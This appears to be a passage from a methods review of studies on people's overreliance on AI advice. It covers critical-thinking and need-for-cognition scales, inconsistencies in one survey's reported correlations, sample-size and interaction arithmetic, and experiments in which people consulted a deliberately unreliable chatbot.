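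The three-part structure fitted well in both American samples, and the parts correlated at 0.45 to 0.49 in the first. Lau and colleagues also fitted a model with one overall factor above the three parts. With only three parts, this model always fits exactly as well as one in which the parts correlate without an overall factor, so its good fit is not evidence of an overall trait. In the first sample, the overall factor accounted for about half of the variation in each part.

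The total score is the average of the three part scores, so a high total can hide a low verification score. Suppose one person checks everything but has little interest in how AI works or how it affects society, and scores 5, 2 and 2, for a total of 3.0. Another rarely checks anything but is fascinated by the technology and its ethics, and scores 2, 5 and 5, for a total of 4.0. The second person counts as the better critical thinker, though the first is surely less likely to act on a court case that AI invented. Researchers interested in overreliance have good reason to report the verification score separately.

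The wording makes some items hard to disagree with. Five of the 13 contain the word "sometimes", so someone who checks one answer in twenty could agree that they sometimes consult other sources, and so could someone who checks nearly all of them. Another item is about whether checking is important, not whether the respondent does it.

### What the AI scale correlates with

Lau and colleagues compared the new scale with older measures in the sample of 376. The first three correlations are between their model's overall factor and total scores on the other questionnaires. The last comes from a simple regression.

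| Comparison measure | Reverse-scored items | Correlation with the AI scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sosu's disposition scale | 0 of 11 | 0.70 |
| Need for cognition | 9 of 18 | 0.36 |
| Actively open-minded thinking, 13 items | 8 of 13 | 0.20 |
| CRT2 (four puzzles) | Not applicable | −0.09 |

The correlation of 0.70 is partly due to the wording of the items, since some are Sosu's statements with AI added. It still shows that the adaptation worked and that the new scale mostly measures the general inclination in a new setting. The correlation of 0.20 with the open-mindedness scale is low for two measures of careful thinking. Someone can agree that people should revise their conclusions and still accept what a chatbot says without checking it, and many of the AI items aren't about revising beliefs.

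A tendency to agree with every statement might explain part of this pattern. None of the AI scale's items is reverse-scored, and its correlations with the three other questionnaires fall as their share of reversed items rises. But there is evidence against a large effect. Lau and colleagues also measured dependence on AI with statements that all point towards dependence, so people who agree with everything would score high on both scales. The correlation between the two was −0.01. In the second sample, which included only AI users, it was 0.19, and the AI scale's correlation with emotional attachment to AI was 0.28, so the tendency to agree may have had some effect there. The AI scale was unrelated to a measure of the wish to look good (0.01).

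Lau and colleagues predicted that high scorers would do better on the CRT2, but the high scorers did not. The researchers blame the test, since more than four in five participants solved at least two of its four puzzles and it depends on numeracy and familiarity. Those objections are fair (see the previous section), but the researchers made their prediction before raising them, and the result is another case of self-rated critical thinking failing to track tested reasoning.

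### Predicting what people check

The most relevant evidence comes from the last of the six studies, in which 191 people filled in the scale and then judged 12 statements shown by a chatbot as "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Half of the statements were true. Half came with a link to a relevant page, and the others had no link, a broken one, or one to an irrelevant page. Participants then reported how many statements they had verified and how, and wrote for five minutes about the effects of AI. The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the total score explained.

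| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of checking | One question to the participant | 2% |
| Number of checking methods | Participant ticks a list | 3% |
| Accuracy on all 12 statements | Right answers, with "unsure" counted as wrong | 6% |
| Accuracy with a relevant link | The same | 1% (not significant) |
| Accuracy without a relevant link | The same | 8% |
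| Depth of reflection, self-rated | Slider from 0 to 100 | 9% |
| Depth of reflection, scored | A language model grades the text | 3% |

People who scored one point higher on the scale were, on average, about 7 percentage points more accurate, which is a little under one more statement right out of 12. The correlation is about 0.25, which is respectable for a questionnaire predicting behaviour.

The result is arguably partly circular. People who say they often check AI content, and a few minutes later report that they checked most of the statements, have answered nearly the same question twice. The writing task has the same problem, because its instructions suggested discussing society and ethics just after the reflection items had asked participants whether they think about those things. Questions about a specific behaviour also generally predict that behaviour better than questions about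 a broad trait do, so an AI scale should predict AI use better than a general scale even if it measures nothing new.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported outcomes share a method with the scale, so they rely on the accuracy scores, which participants could not raise just by describing themselves as careful. They also point out that participants completed the scale before the task, so doing well on the task can't have led people to rate themselves higher. The null result for the wish to look good also supports their case, though it came from a different sample. However, answering five items about checking AI before the task may have prompted people to check.

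The accuracy result is hard to interpret. If the scale measures a habit of checking, it should predict accuracy best when a relevant page is one click away, because checking is easiest then. In that case, the total score explained only 1% of the variation, and the verification part 3%. The total score predicted accuracy best when the chatbot offered no useful evidence. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked elsewhere, even though the instructions said that other tools were not necessary. That is plausible, since high scorers did report using more methods.

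Another possible explanation is that high scorers were more willing to commit to an answer. On six true-or-false statements without useful evidence, someone who guesses would be expected to score 50%, while someone who always answers "unsure" would score 0% because that answer is marked wrong, even if both know and check equally much. Lau and colleagues found that high scorers chose "unsure" somewhat less often, even when there was good evidence to read (a difference just short of significance). High scorers might also have already known more, and the researchers note that they did not measure prior knowledge. Counting how often people accepted false statements and how often they accepted true ones, as in the signal-detection measures described earlier, would help to separate these explanations.

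Whether the AI scale predicts accuracy better than a general one is untested, because participants in the fact-checking study did not also complete a general scale. Either result is plausible. If Sosu's scale correlated at 0.20 with accuracy on this task, the AI scale's correlation with accuracy would drop from 0.25 to about 0.16 after controlling for Sosu's, given the 0.70 correlation between the two scales. Researchers would need roughly 315 people to detect that reliably. If Sosu's scale correlated at 0.30 with accuracy, the AI scale would add almost nothing (0.06).

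Despite the circularity, a university can reasonably use the scale to find students who don't check AI answers, because it is a careful way of asking them. The scale is much less useful to a researcher who wants to explain why some people check, because saying that they are the sort of person who checks hardly explains it.

### Asking people whether they thought critically

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about particular tasks, whereas the AI scale covers habits over many occasions. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example, participants reported whether they had done any critical thinking (yes or no) and rated how the AI had changed the effort needed for six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating work, on a scale from much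 less to much more. Some interface trials use similar self-ratings as an outcome (see "Interfaces that explain or make people think first").

Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Among the features of the task, the strongest predictor was how confident they were that the AI could do it. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported critical thinking. If 60% of people would report it at one level of confidence, about 43% would at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI raised the odds by about 30%. Overall trust in AI made no difference once the model included confidence for the specific task, which suggests that a single trust question would not have shown the relationship.

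Participants who answered "yes" in this survey counted several different activities as critical thinking. When explaining what they had done, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the sources that the AI had cited, but 45 described adjusting the style of the text and 30 described writing or revising prompts. All of these may count as critical thinking, but changing the tone of an email doesn't catch a false claim in it. The researchers had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped them understand the question and may have made them more likely to answer yes.

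The effort ratings are even more ambiguous. In 55% to 79% of the ratings, depending on the activity, people said AI had reduced the effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the AI may have supported people's thinking or done some of it for them, that people may have thought less, or that they may have confused effort in general with the effort of thinking critically. They saw signs of this confusion in participants' comments, particularly when people were happy with the AI's answer. Someone who reads an answer, correctly judges it to be fine and moves on would also report little effort. The survey can't distinguish that person from one who accepted a wrong answer, because nobody checked the work.

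Lee and colleagues measured disposition with an existing questionnaire on the tendency to reflect. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it had about 68% higher odds of reporting critical thinking on a task. As with the AI scale, this result links one self-report to another, and the questionnaire predicted none of the six effort ratings.

### The correlation between AI use and critical thinking

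*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation between frequent AI use and critical-thinking ability. The study surveyed 666 people in Britain recruited through social media, nearly half of whom held doctorates. Gerlich attributes the correlation partly to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. News coverage repeated this causal explanation, as in PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025).

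Gerlich measured critical thinking with eight self-ratings from 1 to 6, such as how often people compare several sources and how confident they are in spotting fake news. The article describes a questionnaire with items from Halpern's test that covered both self-reported and assessed skills, but the questionnaire in its appendix has no question with a right answer, so it did not measure abilities. Four of the eight self-ratings concern AI, including how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. A question on cross-checking AI answers against other sources is in the section on AI use, although it closely resembles the ones counted as critical thinking.

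So the correlation links how much people say they use AI with how carefully they say they treat information. That could still be informative, and a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain it, since that would make the correlation more positive. But one table gives the correlation as −0.49 and the next as −0.68. The article's text attaches −0.494 to the question about evaluating sources, so −0.49 may describe that one item instead of the whole score. Gerlich also reports a regression that predicts critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, and explains 24% of the variation. If AI use alone correlated at −0.68 with the same score, it would explain 46%, and adding predictors can't lower that, so the two results can't both describe the same variables in the same sample.

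Gerlich's *Correction* (September 2025) does not address this. It replaces a table on "deep thinking activities" (how often people read, solve puzzles or debate) that had duplicated the one on critical-thinking scores, and states that the conclusions are unaffected. The new table's figures for education are still nearly identical to those in the critical-thinking table, though the two are supposed to cover different outcomes. In both, education accounts for most of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with its reported correlation of 0.34 with critical thinking. The table that Gerlich cites as showing the effect of AI use on critical thinking has rows for education, gender, occupation and age, but none for AI use.

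The evidence on offloading is weak. Gerlich reports that AI use and offloading correlate at 0.89 in one table and 0.72 in the other. The offloading questions cover search engines, smartphones and dependence on digital devices, so they probably measure much the same thing as the questions about AI use. And because people answered all the questions at one time, the data fit equally well with the opposite explanation, that people who dislike checking things are drawn to tools that save them the trouble.

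Lau and colleagues found the opposite relationship. Among their 290 AI users, those who used AI more often scored higher on the AI scale (0.26), and the link was clearest for motivation and verification. The samples differ, since more than nine in ten of Lau's participants used AI at least a few times a week, and Gerlich's questions about AI use also covered voice assistants and recommendation systems. The wording of the scale may matter too. Someone who checks five of the 50 answers they get from a chatbot each week can honestly agree with "I often check AI content", while someone who asks two questions and checks both answers may hesitate over the word "often".

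## How a trait score enters the analysis

A claim such as "the trait protects people from bad advice" depends on both what the score measures and the statistical model that links it to behaviour. Even with the right instrument, researchers can quote the wrong coefficient, test too few people, or mistake skill at the task for resistance to advice.

### The model for one trial

Suppose researchers give everyone several questions with wrong AI advice, show half of the participants a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and measure everyone's need for cognition (NFC). They would usually fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of following the advice. The odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so a follow rate of 80% gives odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.4. For one trial with wrong advice, the model is

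log-odds of following = b0 + b1 × condition + b2 × trait + b3 × condition × trait

Condition is 0 without the warning and 1 with it. Trait is the participant's NFC score, in standard deviations above or below the average.

- b0 is the log-odds of following for a person with average NFC who saw no warning.
- b1 is the effect of the warning on a person with average NFC.
- b2 is the difference that one standard deviation of NFC makes among people who saw no warning.
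- b3 is the change in the warning's effect for each standard deviation of NFC.

With invented values of 1.4, −0.8, −0.3 and −0.3, the model predicts these rates of following wrong advice:

| Need for cognition | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 85% | 77% |
| Average | 80% | 65% |
| One standard deviation above average | 75% | 50% |

A negative b2 supports the claim that the trait protects people, because it means those high in NFC follow wrong advice less often even without a warning. A negative b3 supports a different claim, that the warning works better on people high in NFC. If b2 were zero and b3 negative, the trait would make no difference to people using a chatbot without a warning.

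Even a clearly negative b2 shows only that high scorers follow wrong advice less. To show that they are better at telling right advice from wrong, researchers also need trials with right advice and a test of whether the trait's effect differs between right and wrong advice.

The meaning of b1 and b2 also depends on how researchers code the variables. If they entered NFC as a raw score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the same data would give a b1 of +0.7. The warning would seem to increase overreliance, but b1 would be its effect on a person scoring zero, which is impossible on that scale. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average from each score first. As von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) explain in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, this changes other coefficients but leaves the interaction, b3, and its precision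 unchanged.

The direction of an interaction can also depend on the unit. Suppose a warning cuts the rate at which low scorers follow advice from 95% to 88%, and the rate for high scorers from 60% to 50%. The drop is larger for high scorers in percentage points (10 against 7) but larger for low scorers in log-odds (0.95 against 0.41). Von Hippel and Schuetze note that the two units give compatible answers when all rates are between about 20% and 80%, and they recommend checking both when some are near 0% or 100%. People often follow more than 90% of correct advice, so comparisons between correct and wrong advice need this check.

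Some researchers enter the trait as two groups instead of a score. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a plan to add up six NFC items (for a total of 6 to 30) and split participants at the median into "low" and "high" groups. If the median were 21.5, people scoring 21 and 22 would be in different groups, while people scoring 22 and 30 would be in the same one. For normally distributed scores, a median split shrinks a correlation by about a fifth, so a study needs over 50% more participants to detect it.

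### What noise costs

The earlier calculation for a noisy scale assumed a perfectly measured outcome. When the outcome is noisy too, both losses apply:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the outcome)

The 7-item scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) had a reliability of 0.61 in the Finnish data described earlier. The outcome might be the share of wrong advice a person rejects over four trials. If behaviour on any two of those trials correlates at 0.2, the formula for alpha gives that share a reliability of 0.50. A true correlation of 0.30 between AOT and that share would then appear as 0.30 × √(0.61 × 0.50), or about 0.17.

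Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The table gives the approximate sample size needed for 80% power when the true correlation is 0.30.

| Reliability of the scale | Reliability of the outcome | Observed correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 126 |
| 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 176 |
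| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 203 |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 283 |

A team that ignored the noise and recruited 85 people would detect the relationship only about a third of the time and might well report that open-mindedness does not matter.

Lau and colleagues obtained a reliability of 0.85 with the 13-item AOT scale, which would lower the required sample from 283 to 203. Keeping the poor scale but increasing the wrong-advice trials from four to 16 would raise the reliability of the outcome to 0.80 and lower the requirement to 176. Experimenters who choose their questionnaire carefully but give each person only three or four wrong answers are probably neglecting the larger source of noise.

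In a model fitted to single trials, like the one above, noise in the scale shrinks b2, while noise in the outcome mostly makes the estimate of b2 less precise. Both reduce power by a similar amount. Each participant has only one trait score, so ten trials from each of 100 people provide much less information about b2 than single trials from 1,000 people would. Researchers therefore use mixed models, which account for the similarity among one person's answers.

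### Why interactions need more people

Testing b3 means testing whether an effect differs between people, and such differences are hard to estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose a study has N participants, half of whom see a warning, and half of each group are high in NFC. The average effect of the warning is a difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The interaction is a difference between two differences. It involves four averages, each based on N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is one quarter as large. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that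 ratio, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 16 times as many participants.

The factor depends on how much the effect varies. In the table, the warning always cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points on average.

| Cut among low scorers | Cut among high scorers | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 points | 10 points | 16 times |
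| 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 0 points | 40 points | 40 points | The same |

Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default. In that case, a study with 80% power to detect the warning's average effect has 10% power to detect the interaction. If the interaction reaches significance, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average.

David Baranger's tutorial *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a factor of 4 for the sample needed to detect an interaction half the size of the main effect. This differs from Gelman's figure because Baranger expresses both effects as correlations. Halving a correlation roughly quadruples the required sample, from about 123 people for 0.25 to about 500 for 0.125. An interaction half as large as the main effect in percentage points has a correlation only a quarter as large.

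Von Hippel and Schuetze report that the median published interaction in psychology is only 0.05 standard deviations. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, estimated that a typical psychology study has 18% power to detect an interaction even if it is as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. At 18% power, about 22% of significant results are false if half the interactions tested are real, and 58% are false if one in six is real. In four large replication projects, about one in five interactions replicated, compared with half of main effects.

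Von Hippel and Schuetze think unreliable measurement is usually a minor part of this problem in experiments, because researchers know exactly which condition each person was in. But a trait score is measured with error. A reliability of 0.61 shrinks the interaction by about a fifth, so the study needs roughly 64% more people for the same power.

Researchers sometimes skip the interaction test and analyse high and low scorers separately. If a warning has a significant effect among high scorers but not among low scorers, this doesn't show that NFC matters, because one result may fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside. Von Hippel and Schuetze illustrate the problem with a large experiment on class size in Tennessee. The benefit of small classes looked twice as large for black pupils (0.31 standard deviations) as for white pupils (0.15). Several papers reported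 this as a difference, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.12). An AI experiment should test whether the two effects differ from each other, not whether each differs from zero.

### What accuracy mixes together

Many studies report accuracy on wrong-advice trials instead of the follow rate. If people can choose whether to ask the AI, and following wrong advice always gives a wrong answer, then

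accuracy = (1 − c) × a + c × (1 − f) × r

Here c is the chance of asking, a is accuracy without the AI, f is the chance of following the advice after asking, and r is accuracy after rejecting it. Two hypothetical people both follow 80% of the wrong advice they ask for and are right 70% of the time when they reject it.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of asking (c) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy without the AI (a) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
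| Right without asking | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 |
| Right after rejecting the advice | 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.08 | 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Ben is right 1.5 times as often as Ana, though he is no better at resisting bad advice. If Ben also has the higher NFC score, NFC will predict accuracy when the AI is wrong, and readers may conclude that people who enjoy thinking are better at spotting the AI's errors. To match Ben's accuracy only by resisting more advice, Ana would have to lower her follow rate from 80% to about 51%.

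This is close to what Shaw and Nave found for NFC in their first experiment (see "Asking an AI and following its wrong answers").

People can avoid some bad advice by asking the AI less often, so a difference in the asking rate, c, is worth reporting. But they also miss correct advice, and a difference in c calls for a different remedy from a difference in the follow rate, f. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by reporting c, f and unaided accuracy separately, as long as the experiment includes some trials without the AI.

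The follow rate covers only the questions people chose to ask about. Someone who enjoys puzzles may ask only about the ones they couldn't solve, where they have little basis for rejecting the answer, while someone who asks about everything will sometimes already know that the AI is wrong. High scorers could therefore have a higher follow rate even if they would resist advice better on the same questions. Showing everyone the advice on every question avoids this problem, but researchers then can't see who would have asked.

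### When to measure the trait

Many experimenters put the trait scales at the end so that the questions cannot influence the task, but the task can then influence the answers. A person who has just struggled with seven puzzles may be less inclined to agree that thinking is fun, in which case b2 would partly reflect the effect of performance on the trait score.

The problem gets worse if the experimental conditions affect the score differently. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why with an imaginary civics class meant to increase voting. The class raises political interest mostly among students who were already inclined that way, so those still uninterested afterward are unusually hard to reach. Uninterested students who never took the class are more mixed. Comparing turnout between these two uninterested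 groups could make a useful class look harmful. Random assignment made the class and no-class groups comparable, but sorting students by an interest level that the class had changed undid that. Among 75 political science experiments published between 2012 and 2014, they found that 35 had adjusted for or selected on variables that the treatment might have affected. Nine had used a variable that their own analyses showed the treatment did affect.

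Working with an AI can change how people describe themselves. In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave some of 300 people AI advice on planning events, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and their own planning. Confidence in a task is easier to shift than a trait, but there is now evidence that trait scores can shift too. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, assigned 400 people to a conversation with a language model about intellectual humility or an unrelated conversation of the same length. In the humility conversation, the model explained the idea, asked probing questions and had people invent situations in which humility helps. Scores on a six-item humility scale rose by 0.19 points more in the humility group on a seven-point scale (0.46 standard deviations),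 and the gap was the same two weeks later.

This result may not apply to most experiments on AI advice. The conversation taught people what humility is and why it is good, then asked them how humble they were, so some may have learned which answers to give. Few experiments on AI advice do anything similar, so the group that had the unrelated conversation is a better comparison. Its scores before and after correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.80 in the humility group, so an ordinary conversation hardly changed how people ranked. The risk of changing trait scores is greatest when the treatment resembles the trait, as when a chatbot asks people to reconsider a belief and they then fill in a scale on revising beliefs. One study of conspiracy beliefs measured AOT after the treatment (see "Persuasion and misinformation by AI").

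Measuring the trait first also carries a risk. Five questions about enjoying hard thinking, asked just before a set of puzzles, may lead people to try harder or feel embarrassed to ask the AI. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) compares the risks of the two orders formally. It shows that, without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from either order even whether an interaction is positive or negative. That result allows for extreme cases, such as the questions reversing everybody's behaviour. The paper also discusses two empirical checks in political science that found little difference between orders, though one of the research teams warned against generalising.

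For traits such as NFC, asking before the task therefore seems less risky, and asking in a separate session some days earlier is better still. When a separate session is too expensive, researchers can randomly ask half of the participants before the task and half after it, then compare the results. This comparison needs a large sample because it tests whether an interaction differs between the two halves of the study.

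### Ability and other things left out

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, so b2 may reflect anything that goes along with the trait. Ability is the obvious candidate, because it raises a in the accuracy formula and makes errors easier to spot. The correlations used earlier were 0.43 between AOT and intelligence and an assumed 0.40 between intelligence and rejecting wrong advice. Even if AOT had no effect of its own, it would still correlate with rejecting wrong advice at 0.43 × 0.40, or 0.17. Researchers who find such a correlation without measuring ability cannot tell whether AOT or ability is responsible.

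Ability can also confound b3, the condition × NFC interaction. A warning may work better on people high in NFC only because they tend to be better at finding the mistake once they look. Adding ability to the model as a single term does not rule this out. The researchers also have to add condition × ability, so that the model estimates b3 while controlling for that interaction.

"Controlling for" ability removes only as much of it as the test captures, as the earlier example of a partial correlation showed. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Hot weather increases both, and they correlated at 0.49 across 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of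 how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still significant. The ratings captured temperature only partly, so ice cream sales still carried information about temperature that helped predict deaths. The false link persisted in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

In the same way, an AOT score can reflect ability that a short test doesn't measure. In the example where AOT has no effect of its own, controlling for an ability test with a reliability of 0.64 would leave AOT with a partial correlation of about 0.07 instead of zero. That correlation would be significant about 21% of the time with 283 participants and about 80% of the time with 1,600, compared with the nominal 5%.

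Larger samples increase power, but when ability is measured imprecisely they also make a false finding of an independent trait effect more likely. Pooling several experiments makes a small correlation that remains after adjusting for ability look well established, and Westfall and Yarkoni found false-positive rates as high as 76% in samples of 30,000. They recommend a structural equation model, which estimates the traits separately from the measurement error but depends on a good estimate of each measure's reliability. A longer ability test also helps. When neither is possible, a small partial correlation after adjusting for three puzzles or a two-minute test is weak evidence for an independent effect of the trait.

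The habit of agreeing with statements is another omitted variable. It raises scores on the three NFC items used by Wolczynski and colleagues, but lowers them on the three items in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Agreeing with those items, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", indicates low NFC. If people with this habit also tend to accept what an AI tells them, the 2026 items would make NFC look more protective than it is.

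### Many scales, many tests

A study with four trait scales and three outcomes (asking, following and accuracy) can test 12 relationships. If none exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing whether each relationship differs between two conditions doubles the number of tests and raises the chance to 71%. Correlated outcomes lower these figures somewhat, but a single significant result among a dozen is still weak evidence.

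The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests, each would need a p-value below about 0.004. This works only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they left out of the paper. Von Hippel and Schuetze therefore recommend publicly listing the planned interactions, with a reason for each, before collecting data.

Researchers can enter a trait score in several ways, and each one they try adds another hidden test. Uri Simonsohn, writing on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suspects that many published interactions arose when a disappointing result became significant after researchers split the sample at the median or removed some participants. Follow-up studies that avoid these practices need large samples. If a first experiment with 100 people in two groups shows that a warning works, a second one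 testing whether some characteristic weakens its effect by 70% needs 800 people to match the first one's power.

Researchers are most tempted to search for people an interface helped when it fails on average. Von Hippel and Schuetze advise particular caution in this case, because effects tend to vary less between people when the average effect is close to zero. A claim that a design made no difference overall but reduced overreliance among people high in NFC needs support from a prediction made in advance, a significant interaction and preferably a replication.

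## Asking an AI and following its wrong answers

When AI advice is optional, people follow an AI's wrong answer only if they ask for advice and then accept it. A trait could affect either step. Shaw and Nave recorded both, and they conclude that people low in need for cognition (NFC) "surrender" more readily to AI. They have modest evidence that these people ask more often, and weaker evidence that these people accept more wrong answers after asking.

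### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Shaw and Nave add a third, processing done by an AI outside the head, and call adopting its answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the work to managers, reports the researchers' view that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments were narrower and measured whether people consulted a chatbot, whether they gave its answer, and whether they got the puzzle right.

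Shaw and Nave's preprint reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers. All three used the seven Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) puzzles and the secretly unreliable chatbot described earlier, then measured traits. The trait measures were short: three statements on trust in AI, five NFC items and a 13-question intelligence test.

In the first experiment, accuracy was 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. The second experiment had 485 participants and gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450 participants, about half of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. In the second and third experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on six puzzles and worked alone on one.

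The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after asking it. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, roughly estimated from the group averages.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
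| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong advice about as often as right advice. Some may have asked and then run out of time, which would lower both rates. With payment and feedback, people followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Feedback on each puzzle also showed people that the chatbot was unreliable, which users seldom learn so quickly. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on the puzzle people solved alone from 42% to 64%, so part of the improvement probably came from people trying harder in general.

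Shaw and Nave also sorted participants in the second experiment by how often they asked the chatbot. With no time limit, people who asked at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who asked at least twice solved 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, the two groups did about equally well overall. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the frequent askers would solve 74%, far more than the others.

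### Need for cognition in the first experiment

Shaw and Nave report the trait results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.65 for asking the AI means that the odds of asking are 35% lower for someone whose score is one standard deviation higher. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Trait | Asking the chatbot | Solving puzzles despite wrong advice | Following wrong advice after asking |
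|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45–0.93) | 1.86 (1.26–2.75) | 0.74 (0.36–1.51) |
| Intelligence | 0.70 (0.48–1.02) | 1.96 (1.33–2.88) | 0.23 (0.12–0.44) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14–2.35) | 0.36 (0.24–0.54) | 3.47 (1.79–6.73) |
| Need for closure | 0.96 (0.72–1.28) | 0.84 (0.56–1.24) | 2.11 (1.05–4.25) |

If a person with average NFC asks the AI on 54% of puzzles, someone one standard deviation higher would ask on about 43%. When the AI's advice is wrong, the person with higher NFC would be right on about 46% of puzzles, compared with 32% for the person with average NFC. These percentages are converted from odds ratios and probably overstate the differences between groups, because the odds ratios come from mixed models, which describe the effect for a typical individual.

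The third column comes closest to what most people mean by resisting faulty AI, and its NFC result is not significant (p = 0.41). The interval is too wide to tell whether NFC reduces or increases overreliance. If an average person follows 80% of the wrong advice, the interval allows anything from 59% to 86% for a person with higher NFC.

The accuracy formula given earlier helps explain the advantage in the second column. For an average person who asks on 53% of the puzzles with wrong advice, follows 80% of that advice, solves 46% of puzzles alone and solves 73% after rejecting the advice, the formula gives an accuracy of 29%, close to the observed 32%. Reducing only the asking rate, by the amount associated with one standard deviation of NFC, raises accuracy to about 33%. Also reducing the follow rate, by the non-significant odds ratio of 0.74, brings it to 34%. Together, the two changes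 add about 5 points, while the reported odds ratio for accuracy implies a gain of about 15.

The rest presumably comes mostly from skill, because people high in NFC tend to do a little better on CRT puzzles. The 121 people who worked alone also filled in the NFC scale, so Shaw and Nave could check how strongly it predicted accuracy without AI.

Shaw and Nave describe the 1.86 as an effect on puzzles with wrong advice, but their chart of the trait results comes from models of how each trait changes the gap between puzzles with right advice and puzzles with wrong advice. If the 1.86 describes a change in that gap, the conversion to 46% is invalid.

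The first experiment tested four traits against three outcomes, which makes 12 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.004. The link between need for cognition (NFC) and accuracy passes that threshold (p = 0.002), but the link between NFC and asking the AI doesn't (p = 0.019). The correction may be too strict because Shaw and Nave specified the scales in advance, but the link between NFC and asking still needed replication.

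### The second experiment and the pooled estimates

In the second experiment, people with higher NFC were somewhat less likely to be frequent askers, but the result was not significant (p = 0.10). Among those who asked, NFC did not significantly predict whether they followed the chatbot (odds ratio about 0.84, p = 0.16). Time pressure did not change either result.

The results for intelligence differed more between the two experiments. In the first, it was the strongest protection against following wrong advice, with an odds ratio of 0.23. In the second, its odds ratio for following advice was about 1.09 and not significant. The outcomes may not be the same, though, because the second analysis seems to cover right and wrong advice together. Intelligent users who accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones could easily show no overall tendency to follow advice more or less often.

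Shaw and Nave also compared the average NFC of frequent and infrequent askers in the second experiment. Infrequent askers scored 3.57 out of 5 and frequent askers 3.36, which the paper reports as a very strong result (t = −6.18). But the test has over 2,400 degrees of freedom for only 485 people, so it appears to treat each puzzle as if a different person had answered it. Since each person contributed six or seven puzzles, the correct t-value would be around 2.3 to 2.5. The difference would still be significant, at roughly p = 0.02, but the evidence would be much weaker.

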